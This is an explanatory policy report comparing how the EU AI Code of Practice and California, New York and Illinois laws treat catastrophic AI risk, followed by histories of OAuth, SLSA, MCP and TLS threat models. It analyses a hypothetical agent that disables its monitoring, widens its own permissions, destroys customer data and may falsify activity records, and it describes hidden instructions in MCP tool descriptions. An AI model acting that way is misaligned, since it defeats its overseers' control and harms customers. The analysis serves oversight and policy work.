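The final text restored a little of the weight that rights harms had lost. When companies compile a list of possible systemic risks, they must now draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and abuse images, and they must describe this process to the AI Office. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) presents these harms as part of the identification step. A company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. If it does find one, it may use other criteria where measurable tiers don't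 suit the risk, but it can't do this for the four mandatory risks.

### What the Code shows about consensus

Loss of control stayed on the list throughout, while a harm with many documented cases became optional. Loss of control was arguably the most speculative risk on the list, and companies disagreed about it in their own frameworks. If consensus removed catastrophic risks first, it should have been among the first to go.

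This is good evidence against the simple form of the claim, but consensus alone did not produce the Code. The chairs wrote the text and decided how to use the comments. The AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome, and one of them, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists to warn about loss of control. The legal definition also favoured risks from advanced capabilities. A committee of companies working without that definition might have produced a different list.

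The companies had some leverage because they could refuse to sign. By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

Some duties became weaker for every risk on the list, including the catastrophic ones. The second draft would have had companies define their risk tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale" across all signatories, but the final rules on tiers omit that aim. The second draft also required companies to publish redacted versions of their frameworks and model reports. The final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The chairs said the narrower publication duty fit better with the AI Act. Both changes will make it harder for outsiders to compare how two companies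 treat the same risk.

### Catastrophic risk in three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

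- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

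The definition doesn't mention misalignment, but its third clause covers a model that escapes control for any reason. Its second clause includes theft by false pretences, so it could cover an agent that cheats suppliers without breaching any system, but only if the losses were enormous.

New York's RAISE Act at first used a different threshold for "critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives it as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the December 2025 version. The legislature then amended the law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it now defines catastrophic risk as California's law does. Illinois's SB 315 has a "virtually identical" definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing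 State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that all three laws share the same exclusions, such as lawful federal government activity and information already public in similar form.

| Text | Threshold of harm | Covers a model that evades control? | Deadline for reporting an incident | Independent check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No number | Yes, as loss of control | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Final since July 2025; voluntary |
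| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Yes, above the threshold | 15 days | No compulsory audit | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | Yes, above the threshold | 72 hours | No compulsory audit | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Virtually the same as California | Yes, above the threshold | 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 | Enacted July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

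California's and Illinois's laws expressly shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the third state's law may also do so in some cases of imminent danger to life.

Political bargaining in New York widened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the number of casualties required, but it also weakened enforcement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowers the fines. California's legislature similarly dropped a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030, which a California State Assembly committee analysis describes in an earlier version of SB 53. Both laws still cover catastrophic risk, but some of the duties attached to it became weaker, as also happened in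 the companies' own frameworks.

### An escaped agent and $200 million of damage

Suppose a data storage company uses an agent built on a large developer's model. Nobody attacks the agent, but it disables the monitoring on its work, gives itself wider permissions and destroys customers' data and equipment worth $200 million, without hurting anyone.

Under SB 53, the developer must report the event only if it is a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds.

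| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the escape qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the damage is a fifth of the $1 billion threshold |
| Loss of control causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
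| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The last kind requires no injury or damage, which makes it the closest match in the law to the fear of a deceptive model. It applies only if the model uses deception against the developer, outside a test designed to provoke it. If the agent sent false activity records to the developer's monitoring system, the developer would probably have to report the incident within 15 days. The clause wouldn't apply if the agent deceived only the storage company, even though the definition of catastrophic risk mentions evading a user's control as well as a developer's. It also wouldn't apply if the agent switched off the monitoring without deceiving anyone.

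The statute's clause on loss of control mentions only death and bodily injury, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says that reportable incidents include a loss of control that results in "injury or major property damage". A reader who relied on that summary could wrongly conclude that the example is reportable.

The threshold also applies to each incident separately, so six escapes could each cause $200 million of damage, $1.2 billion in total, without any of them reaching it.

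SB 53's duties before an incident are broader, because catastrophic risk depends on what could foreseeably happen. An escape that cost $200 million is evidence that a similar one could cost more than $1 billion. The developer must therefore follow whatever its published framework requires for such a risk, even if it has no incident to report.

Neither the New York nor the Illinois law would apply to an escape in December 2026. For an escape from January onward, the $200 million would also fall short of the catastrophic threshold in both states. If their incident rules are read the same way as California's, the duty to report would again depend on whether the model had deceived its developer. A developer required to report would have 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer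 knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

The EU Code is clearest about a company's duties before and after its model escapes. A signatory must assess loss of control before putting the model on the market, however small the likely damage. If the escape causes serious harm to property, the company must report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is five days if the event was also a serious cybersecurity breach, for instance because the model copied its own weights, and two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The company must also update its report on the model if the escape materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If it no longer judges them acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary before going further.

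The difference comes from how the texts measure harm. Reporting under the Code depends on what kind of serious harm occurred, while the state laws mostly require an injury or a catastrophe. A high threshold spares officials many minor reports, but they may not hear about a costly escape that would have warned them of a worse one.

### The choices left to the company

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own "frontier AI framework". The legislature decided which outcomes count as catastrophic, and each company describes in its framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and use of outside assessors. Another of the ten is the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight.

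This leaves several parts of the threat model to the company, including what it assumes an adversary can do and which components it trusts. For example, one developer might treat a model's written reasoning as a reliable record of its intentions, while another assumes that a misaligned model would falsify it. The first developer would need far fewer safeguards. Both could publish their assumptions, follow their frameworks and comply with the law. A regulator could act if the first developer failed to check the reasoning as promised, but would find it much harder to object to the developer's decision to trust that reasoning.

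The law limits the company's freedom. It defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, which include a model evading control, so a framework that ignored that risk would be hard to defend. Meta's first framework had no threshold for loss of control and would probably need an addition. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

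A company can still revise its framework, however, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this. The duty to comply may even discourage ambitious promises, because breaking a published one now carries legal risk.

Under the EU Code, companies set their own tiers for acceptable risk, but they must justify them, include a safety margin and give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks. This lets the office examine their choices more closely. Gardhouse and colleagues nevertheless argue that extensive discretion for providers, together with industry involvement in standard-setting, could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

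Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes the state's audits as annual assessments of compliance with the law, with redacted reports for the public. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test its framework required, but wouldn't necessarily check whether the company chose the right test or whether a deceptive model could pass it.

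Shared industry standards may influence which risks survive. A Californian framework first covers how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could cite a consortium's list of risks there, and the developer's framework might then omit whatever the list omits. But the statute's own definition would still apply, so a developer couldn't ignore models that evade control just because a consortium's list left out misaligned models.

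## Which threats did OAuth, SLSA and MCP leave out, and what brought them back?

The harm from leaving a protection out of a shared standard depends partly on how long it stays out. Three software standards, OAuth, SLSA and MCP, were each released without a protection that their designers knew about, and each later regained at least part of it, after delays of four months to more than seven years. OAuth lets one online service act for a user on another. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a software producer protects its code against tampering. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to tools. Most of the restored protections are optional, and in 2026 attackers were still succeeding against systems that didn't use them.

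### OAuth and the stolen token

Before OAuth, a website that printed photos might ask Alice for the password to her account on a photo-sharing site. With OAuth, the photo site gives the printing site a token instead, a string of characters that opens only part of her account and that she can cancel. A group of web developers wrote version 1.0 in 2007. They trusted the two sites to keep their secrets but not the network between them, because many sites did not yet encrypt their traffic. In the protocol's usual mode, the printing site therefore signed every request:

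signature = HMAC(client secret + token secret, method + address + parameters)

HMAC combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The client secret belongs to the printing site, and the token secret comes with Alice's token. The site sends neither secret with the request. The request's parameters include the time and a number that the site uses only once.

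Suppose the printing site writes Alice's token to a log file and a thief reads it. Under OAuth 1.0, he can't use the token alone, because signing a request also takes the two secrets. Even a complete signed request would not help him much. If he changed it to ask for different photos, the signature would no longer match, and if he sent it again unchanged, the photo site would reject the repeated number.

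Version 2.0 replaced signed requests with bearer tokens, which a site accepts from anyone who holds them. The thief can put Alice's token in his own request and download her photos until the token expires or she cancels it. TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, protects the token as it travels between the sites, but not in the log file. Signatures had limits too, since a thief who broke into the printing site and copied its secrets along with the token could sign requests just as the site did.

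The change was made for developers' convenience. In an email exchange that included Google's Laurie (2010), Facebook's David Recordon wrote that it was "the process of generating signatures that was too difficult". The new design drew on a simpler protocol that engineers from Microsoft, Google and Yahoo had drafted around the end of 2009. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Protocol*, the January 2012 draft edited by Eran Hammer, also lists Facebook and Microsoft employees as authors (Hammer, Recordon and Hardt, 2012).

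Hammer had opposed dropping signatures from early on. In *What's the use case for signing OAuth 2.0 requests?* (2010), an exchange with Microsoft's Yaron Goland, he considered an application that follows links to services it has never dealt with. The application must work out whether it is safe to send its token to each one, because a dishonest service could use the token elsewhere. Signing the requests instead removes this problem, since the service receives nothing it can reuse.

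In *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*, Goland replied that any further protection would mean reinventing TLS at another layer. TLS is complicated and hard to get right, so he wanted to see a very good use case before anyone tried, and he hadn't seen one.

The working group considered compromises, including splitting the specification into parts. One participant in *Looking for a compromise on signatures and other open issues* (2010) objected that readers would take the split as permission to skip some parts, and would then choose bearer tokens without understanding the risk. The group split it anyway. The core specification allows other kinds of token, a companion document defines bearer tokens, and a third document, on signed requests, never became a standard. In the terms used for the AI frameworks, OAuth dropped this protection but allowed for one to be added back.

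Hammer (2012) resigned as editor of OAuth 2.0 in the summer of 2012 and took his name off the specification after three years and more than two dozen drafts. He described "death by a thousand cuts" rather than a single cause. According to a news report reproduced in khiaao's *OAuth 2.0* (2012), he found version 2.0 more complex, less useful and, "most importantly, less secure" than its predecessor. The technical complaint, in an excerpt Carvalho (2012) forwarded to a web standards list in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, was that 2.0 had removed all cryptography from the protocol and "relies solely on TLS". A June draft (Hammer-Lahav, Recordon and Hardt, 2012) still carried his name, but the final text, RFC 6749 of October 2012, names only Hardt.

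Other participants saw an ordinary disagreement. One wrote in *Oauth blog post* (2012), a thread on the IETF's general mailing list, that Hammer had stepped down because the group did not agree with certain design decisions. According to another message in the thread, Hammer claimed that makers of enterprise identity systems dominated the discussion. Their influence can't fully explain the missing signatures, because Facebook also wanted signatures removed, for the sake of ordinary web developers.

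Thefts of OAuth credentials soon followed. Dark Reading's *The Road To Hell Is Authenticated By Facebook* describes how the researcher Egor Homakov combined Facebook's login process with a browser bug to obtain credentials for any application that a user had authorised. The missing signatures don't fully explain the attack, because it also depended on the browser bug.

Proof of possession, which requires whoever sends a token to show that they also hold a secret key, returned in stages. In February 2020 the IETF published a method that ties a token to a digital certificate, which suits banks better than small websites. RFC 9449 followed in September 2023 with a method called DPoP. The printing site creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key, and the photo site ties Alice's token to the public one. With every request, the printing site signs a short statement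 that covers the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who finds only the token in a log file again can't use it, as under OAuth 1.0 in 2007. DPoP signs less of the request than OAuth 1.0 did, since it leaves out the parameters.

RFC 9700, the IETF's security advice of January 2025, recommends such tokens but doesn't require them for every application. It does forbid an option in OAuth 2.0 that had users type their password for one service into another company's application, a practice OAuth was created to end.

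### SLSA's missing reviewers

SLSA began as a rule about which code may run on Google's servers. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check that takes place before a program starts. By default, the program must come from code that an engineer other than its author has approved, and from a build system that its author can't tamper with. (To build software is to turn the code that people write into the package that computers run.)

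Google designed the check to reduce insider risk, which covers both a malicious employee and an outsider who uses an employee's credentials. The check limits what one person can do alone, whatever the reason, so it would also constrain an AI coding agent with unintended aims. Google lets staff bypass the check in an emergency and uses other controls for some machine learning code, which changes too quickly for human review.

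Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) offered a version of this to the whole industry. It listed eight points where an attacker could interfere with software, from someone submitting bad code to a user choosing the wrong package, and set out four levels of protection. At the lower levels, a producer supplied provenance, a record of how, where and from what source a package was built. The top level required two-person review of every change and a "hermetic" build, which can't use any component missing from the record.

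When the Open Source Security Foundation released SLSA version 1.0 in April 2023, the maintainers described it as more stable than version 0.1 "but less ambitious". They kept the build and provenance requirements at the first three levels but deferred the top level, everything about source code, and a set of common requirements for running the platforms securely.

The deferred source requirements were fairly modest. The table for SLSA's draft version lists keeping code under version control, verifying and retaining its history, and, at the top level only, having a second person review it. Without these requirements, a contractor could slip a malicious line into the code, and an uncompromised build system would package it and sign an accurate record of the build.

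Each deferred part addresses a different kind of attack:

| Part deferred in 2023 | Attack it could have stopped or hindered | Position in version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person review | A contractor at the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap changed the code to send money to himself | Back, at the highest source level |
| Protected source history | An attacker broke into the server holding the code of the PHP programming language and added two malicious changes | Back, in new source levels and guidance for assessing the systems that hold code |
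| Hermetic build with a complete list of components | A build draws in a malicious component that nobody recorded | Under consideration for a future fourth build level |
| Common requirements for platforms | An intruder or administrator alters the build system itself, as in the SolarWinds attack | Partly covered by assessment guidance; a separate set of levels is only an idea |

Google acknowledged at the launch that review can miss flawed code. When researchers deliberately submitted flawed changes to the Linux operating system, two-person review caught most but not all of them.

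The maintainers deferred these parts because they expected the source requirements and hermetic builds to need changes that would break early users' systems, and they preferred "a small but stable base". Their second reason was that the old levels had made adoption cumbersome, since a producer with excellent builds got no credit until its source controls were equally good. Version 1.0 therefore introduced separate "tracks", each with its own levels, and began with the one for builds.

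The move from one company to many members also played some part. In an article by the security company ReversingLabs, Kim Lewandowski, co-founder of the security firm Chainguard, said that Google had mainly driven the first version. For version 1.0, the working group narrowed the scope to requirements that most of the broader industry had agreed on. This is fairly direct evidence that a consensus process narrowed a company's framework. But the working group also added an explanation of how to check provenance. Version 0.1 had explained only how to produce it, and most of the threats on the list remain unless someone checks it.

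SLSA version 1.0 still listed source threats but did not address them. Its table includes the SushiSwap case, with the remark that two-person review could have caught the change. SLSA's maintainers were unusually open about the omission. *Source integrity threats*, from the release candidate, describes the insider threat and states that version 1.0 "does not address source integrity". Anthropic and OpenAI similarly kept autonomy as a risk in their own frameworks but reduced the duty attached to it.

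npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, began to support provenance at Build Level 2 within a month of the release, according to SLSA's project blog. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the provenance record. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build can't influence another or reach the signing key.

Two attacks in 2026 tested this arrangement. In May, attackers compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for web developers, and a worm spread to more than 170 packages. The attackers had placed malicious files in storage that TanStack's release process shared with less trusted work, and then obtained the publishing credential. Every malicious package carried valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) corrects some reports that the packages had met Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and a platform that met Level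 3 would have blocked the attack. SLSA had never dropped that protection, but it had not been adopted here.

The second attack, at Red Hat, was closer to the threat that version 1.0 had set aside. Attackers used a compromised account to push unauthorised changes, which affected 32 packages (Red Hat, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages*, 2026). The security firm Wiz found that the changes had bypassed code review (quoted in Help Net Security, *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*, 2026). The packages also had valid provenance, because Red Hat's own build process had produced them (Hartman, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, 2026). Red Hat found no compromised version in any of its products.

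SLSA had restored its source protections six months earlier. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 in November 2025, about two years and seven months after version 1.0, with a Source Track of four levels. A customer or registry that required the highest level would have had grounds to reject the Red Hat packages, since nobody could have shown that two people had approved the changes. But the track protects only those who ask for that evidence, and npm's ordinary provenance describes how a package was built, not who approved the changes.

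The restored requirement is also slightly more specific than the old one. SLSA's *Source* requires approval by two "trusted persons", whom it defines as humans, so an AI agent can't count as the second reviewer of another agent's code. An organisation may, however, permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, as long as no one can unilaterally influence its identity or code. The examples are simple programs that copy code or update components. It is less clear whether a coding agent could qualify, because the text it reads can change what it does even if its code is secure.

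SLSA lists the fourth build level and a track for platform operations only as ideas for future versions. Two other tracks are further along, though SLSA's *Current activities* still listed both as drafts in late November 2026. One is for detecting tampering with the computers that perform builds. The other covers components from outside, and its top level would address worms like the one that spread from TanStack.

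### MCP's trusted servers

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. An AI application that supports it can connect to "servers", programs that give the model tools, such as one for searching a mailbox. The first version concentrated on servers that run on the user's computer, where the AI application starts them and they have the same permissions as the user. Its threat model relied on the user to choose trustworthy servers. The specification warned that tools could run arbitrary code and told developers to obtain the user's consent before their applications used one, but acknowledged that the protocol couldn't enforce this.

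It also left out authorisation, which is how a server checks who may use it and for what. Applications and servers could agree on their own arrangements. This was reasonable for a program on the user's own machine, where the operating system already controls access, and it let developers write a simple server in an afternoon. It worked much less well for shared servers on the internet.

Both assumptions soon caused trouble. In the spring of 2025, researchers showed that a malicious server could hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads in full and the user often never sees. A server could also present a harmless description and change it after the user had given approval. That September, researchers found a package that connected AI agents to an email service and secretly sent its author a copy of every message. SLSA wouldn't have helped, because the package's author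 published the malicious code intentionally, and SLSA's maintainers exclude that threat.

Anthropic and the other contributors revised the specification three times in 2025:

- In March they added an optional authorisation scheme for servers on the internet, which uses OAuth.
- In June they required applications to state which server a token is for, and servers to refuse tokens meant for anyone else. A dishonest server can then no longer collect a token and use it on another service.
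- In November they improved the way applications identify themselves to servers they have never met. New rules also made applications that install local servers show the user the command they are about to run.

The June change deals with the problem Hammer described in 2010. Goland had seen no use case strong enough to justify more than bearer tokens, but an AI agent that connects to unfamiliar servers all day is a good candidate. MCP gained years of security work by building on OAuth, but it also took over OAuth's main omission. The 2025 revisions still had applications send bearer tokens, although DPoP had been available since 2023. Someone who steals a token from an agent's log file can use it on the server it was meant for, as in the photo example.

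In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were among the supporters. The existing maintainers kept their say over technical decisions, so the transfer didn't in itself change the threat model. But it gave Anthropic's competitors a formal stake in a protocol that many of them already used.

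In 2026, the security debate returned to the servers on the user's own computer. In April, the company OX Security argued that the way applications start these servers was a design flaw. If a product lets outsiders influence the server settings, they may be able to make it run commands of their choice. Anthropic regarded the behaviour as expected and left developers to check what goes into the settings. The two positions follow from different threat models. Anthropic's is consistent with the original one, in which the settings come from the user, who is trusted. OX Security had looked at products whose developers had broken that assumption, often without noticing that they depended on it.

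None of this deals with a misaligned model. The email agent from the first example would hold a valid token for the mailbox, so it could send a supplier a false claim and still pass every check in the 2025 revisions. The only part of MCP that applies here is the original request for the user's consent, which depends on the application carrying it out and the user paying attention.

### How long the protections took to return

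| Protection | Published without it | Returned | Delay | Status after its return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth: proof that the sender holds a key | October 2012 | February 2020 with certificates; September 2023 with DPoP | 7 years 4 months; 10 years 11 months | Recommended since 2025, not required of everyone |
| SLSA: two-person review | April 2023 | November 2025 | 2 years 7 months | Required only at the highest source level |
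| SLSA: hermetic builds | April 2023 | Not yet | More than 3½ years so far | An idea for a future version |
| MCP: authorisation for servers on the internet | November 2024 | March 2025 | 4 months | Optional |
| MCP: tokens tied to one server | November 2024 | June 2025 | 7 months | Required where a server uses MCP's authorisation scheme |

MCP's contributors were fastest, partly because they could borrow a finished solution. The OAuth group had to design a new one that would work alongside the bearer tokens already used across the web, and SLSA's maintainers had to settle what "review" means for thousands of projects with different habits. MCP was also young and still controlled by one company, so changes upset fewer people. These five protections are a small and favourable sample, since the table leaves out threats that no version mentioned.

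The dates also show only when a protection reappeared in a written specification. The Red Hat attack happened after SLSA had restored two-person review, and thieves can still use most bearer tokens they find.

### Is a narrow standard that people adopt better?

Defenders of narrow standards argue that a modest protection in wide use does more good than a complete one that most people ignore. SLSA is their best evidence. npm adopted Level 2 within weeks, and Level 2 stops attackers who publish an impostor package but can't produce a record from the genuine source. Level 3, which was already available, would have stopped the TanStack attack, but npm's built-in provenance didn't reach that level. If the maintainers had held back version 1.0 until everyone agreed on source review, npm might have had nothing stable to adopt in 2023. Larry Maccherone of Contrast Security, quoted by ReversingLabs,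 thought the narrower scope might be a loss but expected the new structure to help adoption and the standard's later development.

For OAuth, the argument is weaker. The sentence that Recordon was correcting in 2010 called version 1.0 "highly successful", so the more complete standard was in use. Many developers found signing hard, and version 2.0 may well have spread further without it. But someone in the IETF thread about Hammer's resignation said that web developers should ideally just use a library written by specialists. Then only the specialists need to get the signatures right. Bilbie, one of these specialists, had spent weeks writing such a library for version 2.0, and in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to Hell* (2012) he wanted signatures back.

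Partial protection can also mislead people. Jeff Williams, also of Contrast Security, worried that organisations would treat SLSA 1.0 as sufficient and neglect basic measures such as security testing. The reports that credited TanStack's packages with Level 3 show how easily people can be misled, even when a standard's maintainers carefully explain its limits. A buyer who sees "valid provenance" is unlikely to ask which level it refers to.

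Narrowing a standard is easiest to defend when the people who do it write down what they left out and make room for its return. SLSA's maintainers named the deferred parts, kept the threats in their table and created tracks they could add to, so version 1.2 could restore source protection without breaking anything built for the previous version. The OAuth specification left room for other tokens, but the document meant to add them was never finished. CoSAI's charter leaves room for work on misaligned models but doesn't list it as postponed work for members to return to.

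## Whose adversary became the standard at the IETF and the W3C?

The people who designed OAuth disagreed about how to protect a token, but they agreed that the adversary was someone trying to steal it. Two other web standards led to disputes over who the adversary was. TLS, which encrypts web traffic, protects two parties from someone between them but does little if either party is dishonest. Encrypted Media Extensions, a later standard used for streaming films, treats the viewer as a possible thief. Both assumptions came from the businesses of the companies that proposed the standards, and the IETF and the W3C largely kept them.

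### Netscape's eavesdropper

In 1994, Netscape was giving away the first commercial web browser and hoped to sell the matching server software. Few shops would buy it unless customers felt safe sending card numbers over the internet. *TLS*, a 2020 Columbia University lecture by the security researcher Steven Bellovin, describes the company's options. Netscape could have encrypted traffic at a lower level of the computer, but that required help from operating system vendors, who had no reason to cooperate with an unknown start-up. It could also have had customers sign each purchase digitally. Bellovin considers this the best answer in principle, because a signature could cover the goods being bought and give the shop evidence to use in court. But Netscape wasn't a bank, and nobody had built a system for linking a signature to a credit card.

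Netscape therefore put the encryption into the two programs it controlled, the browser and the web server, and called the result the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). Bellovin calls this the worst solution architecturally and says its only advantage was that Netscape could build it. Netscape engineer Hickman (1995) wrote in *The SSL Protocol* that the aim was communication nobody could eavesdrop on. The browser always checks the server's identity, but checking the customer's identity is optional. "Privacy" in this design means privacy from outsiders, since the server receives everything the customer sends.

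Netscape also worked with Microsoft, IBM, Visa and Mastercard on a payment standard that limited what a shop could learn. Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), released in 1997, split a purchase into an order for the shop and payment details for the bank. As *The SET Standard & E-Commerce* explains, the shop doesn't need the card number and the bank doesn't need to know what the customer bought, but the two halves need a link in case of a dispute. SET made that link with a "dual signature":

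dual signature = sign(hash(hash(order) + hash(payment details)))

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and the plus sign means joining two fingerprints end to end. When Alice buys shoes, the shop receives her order, the fingerprint of her payment details, and the signature. It computes the order's fingerprint, joins the two fingerprints, and checks the signature without seeing her card number. The bank receives her payment details and the order's fingerprint instead, so it can check the signature without seeing what she bought.

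SET lost to SSL in the market. Fox (2002), in *Internet TAO*, attributes this to SSL being simple, free for anyone to implement and backed by the leading browser company at a time when "the world couldn't wait" for online shopping. Critics also complained that SET was complex and expensive to install. SET treated the shop as a possible adversary and SSL trusted it, but SSL won mostly for reasons unrelated to that difference.

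This comes close to a threat that was "never offered", because Netscape knew of designs that protected customers from shops but took SSL to the IETF. The dates don't quite support that label, though, since SET came out two years after Hickman's draft and Bellovin's account of the rejected signatures dates from 2020.

The IETF took over SSL to settle a dispute between Netscape and Microsoft. Microsoft had published its own variant, and the two companies agreed to let the IETF standardise the protocol so that the web wouldn't split. The IETF renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS) and changed some details, partly to avoid appearing to approve Netscape's product unaltered. *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Freier, Karlton and colleagues, 1996) was the first IETF draft, and two of its four named authors worked at Netscape. The dispute was over who controlled the protocol, not whom it should protect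 people from, and TLS kept the same adversary as SSL.

### RFC 3552 and the dishonest shop

The IETF published its general threat model, RFC 3552, in 2003, eight years after Hickman's draft. In it, Rescorla and Korver assume a hostile network between two secure computers. These assumptions suit SSL well, but SSL's designers don't seem to have worked from such a model. Rescorla (2003), in *SSL's threat model*, recalled that Hickman wasn't a security specialist and didn't appear to have had a threat model in mind.

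That autumn, the financial cryptographer Ian Grigg argued that the model had the facts backwards, because ordinary computers were insecure and the network between them was "actually remarkably safe". Rescorla (2003), in *WYTM?*, agreed that the computers were insecure, but pointed out that thieves had stolen passwords from network traffic before encrypted logins became common. In a later message quoted by Grigg (2003), in *WYTM?*, Rescorla defended SSL by arguing that it met the consensus threat model. It had come to do so "partly unconsciously, partly due to inertia, and partly due to bullying".

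This account is unusually frank about how an assumption passes from a product into a standard. Netscape wanted to reassure shoppers, and it could only change browsers and servers. Its engineers built a protocol for that situation, and other specialists came to regard the protocol's adversary as the normal one. The IETF then asked everyone writing a new protocol to consider it.

The model leaves out whether Alice should trust the merchant when she buys shoes. UC3M's *E-commerce security*, a set of university slides, raises this question because anyone who obtains a customer's card details can commit fraud with them.

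| What goes wrong with the purchase | Does TLS prevent it? | Treatment in RFC 3552 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network reads Alice's card number | Yes | The main attacker |
| Someone on the network changes the delivery address | Yes | The main attacker |
| Someone on the network poses as the shop | Yes, if the browser checks the shop's certificate | The main attacker |
| An intruder copies card numbers from an honest shop's database | No | Mostly excluded, though designers can limit the damage |
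| The shop itself uses the card number for fraud | No | Not covered by the main assumption |

The last row describes a slightly different problem from the row above it. Rescorla and Korver assume that nobody has compromised the end systems, and that holds for the dishonest shop's server, which does exactly what its owner wants. A hijacked AI agent differs from a misaligned one in the same way.

The assumption is reasonable for a protocol that only carries messages. If Alice chooses to send her card number to a fraudster, encryption can't help her. Rescorla and Korver also qualified the assumption by requiring authors to state which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)" and warning that firewalls do nothing against insiders. They asked designers to consider physical security wherever the compromise of one system could spread widely, as with certificate authorities. They also distinguished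 channel security from object security. An encrypted connection protects an email in transit but not in the recipient's mailbox, whereas encrypting the message itself protects it until the recipient opens it.

Most shoppers never saw these qualifications, and many took the padlock in their browser to mean that the site was honest. Google began replacing the padlock in Chrome in 2023, after a study in which only 11% of participants correctly understood it. In his textbook *SSL and TLS*, Rescorla compares this kind of gap to keeping papers in an unbreakable safe while somebody has hidden a camera in the office.

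### Mass surveillance becomes an attack

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, about how governments collected internet traffic in bulk. The IETF discussed the subject at its Vancouver plenary that November and recorded its decision in RFC 7258 in May 2014. The Register's *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014) warned that the work would be hard because practically every layer of the internet's design dated from "a more innocent era".

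*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) defines an attack as behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating without their agreement, whatever the attacker's motive. A state agency, a company acting legally and a criminal can all use the same techniques, so a protocol can't block some and admit others "no matter how benevolent some might consider them to be". This ruled out an exception for governments that regard their own surveillance as legitimate.

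This definition came with a light duty for designers. Farrell and Tschofenig ask them to have a good answer if somebody wants to know whether they considered mass surveillance, but don't ask for a new section in every specification. They promise only to make such surveillance more expensive or easier to detect, and acknowledge that the IETF doesn't control how companies deploy its standards.

It is debatable whether RFC 7258 added a threat. In a January 2020 exchange reproduced in Hardie's *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution* (2020), Rescorla argued that it mostly changed the emphasis, because RFC 3552's attacker could already read everything on the network and so formally covered mass surveillance. Hardie replied that an attacker who is present on every alternative channel and can compare records over many years is harder to picture from the older text. Farrell and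 Tschofenig had noted in 2014 that existing IETF standards generally did not deal with such surveillance, or with what an observer can learn from the timing and size of encrypted messages. Designers' threat model had therefore included an attacker with these abilities for years, but they had not built defences to match.

RFC 7258 also affected later work. *Confidentiality Threat Model* (Barnes, 2015) describes the surveillance threat in more detail. It came from the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises on the internet's overall design. By 2020, most traffic on many networks was encrypted.

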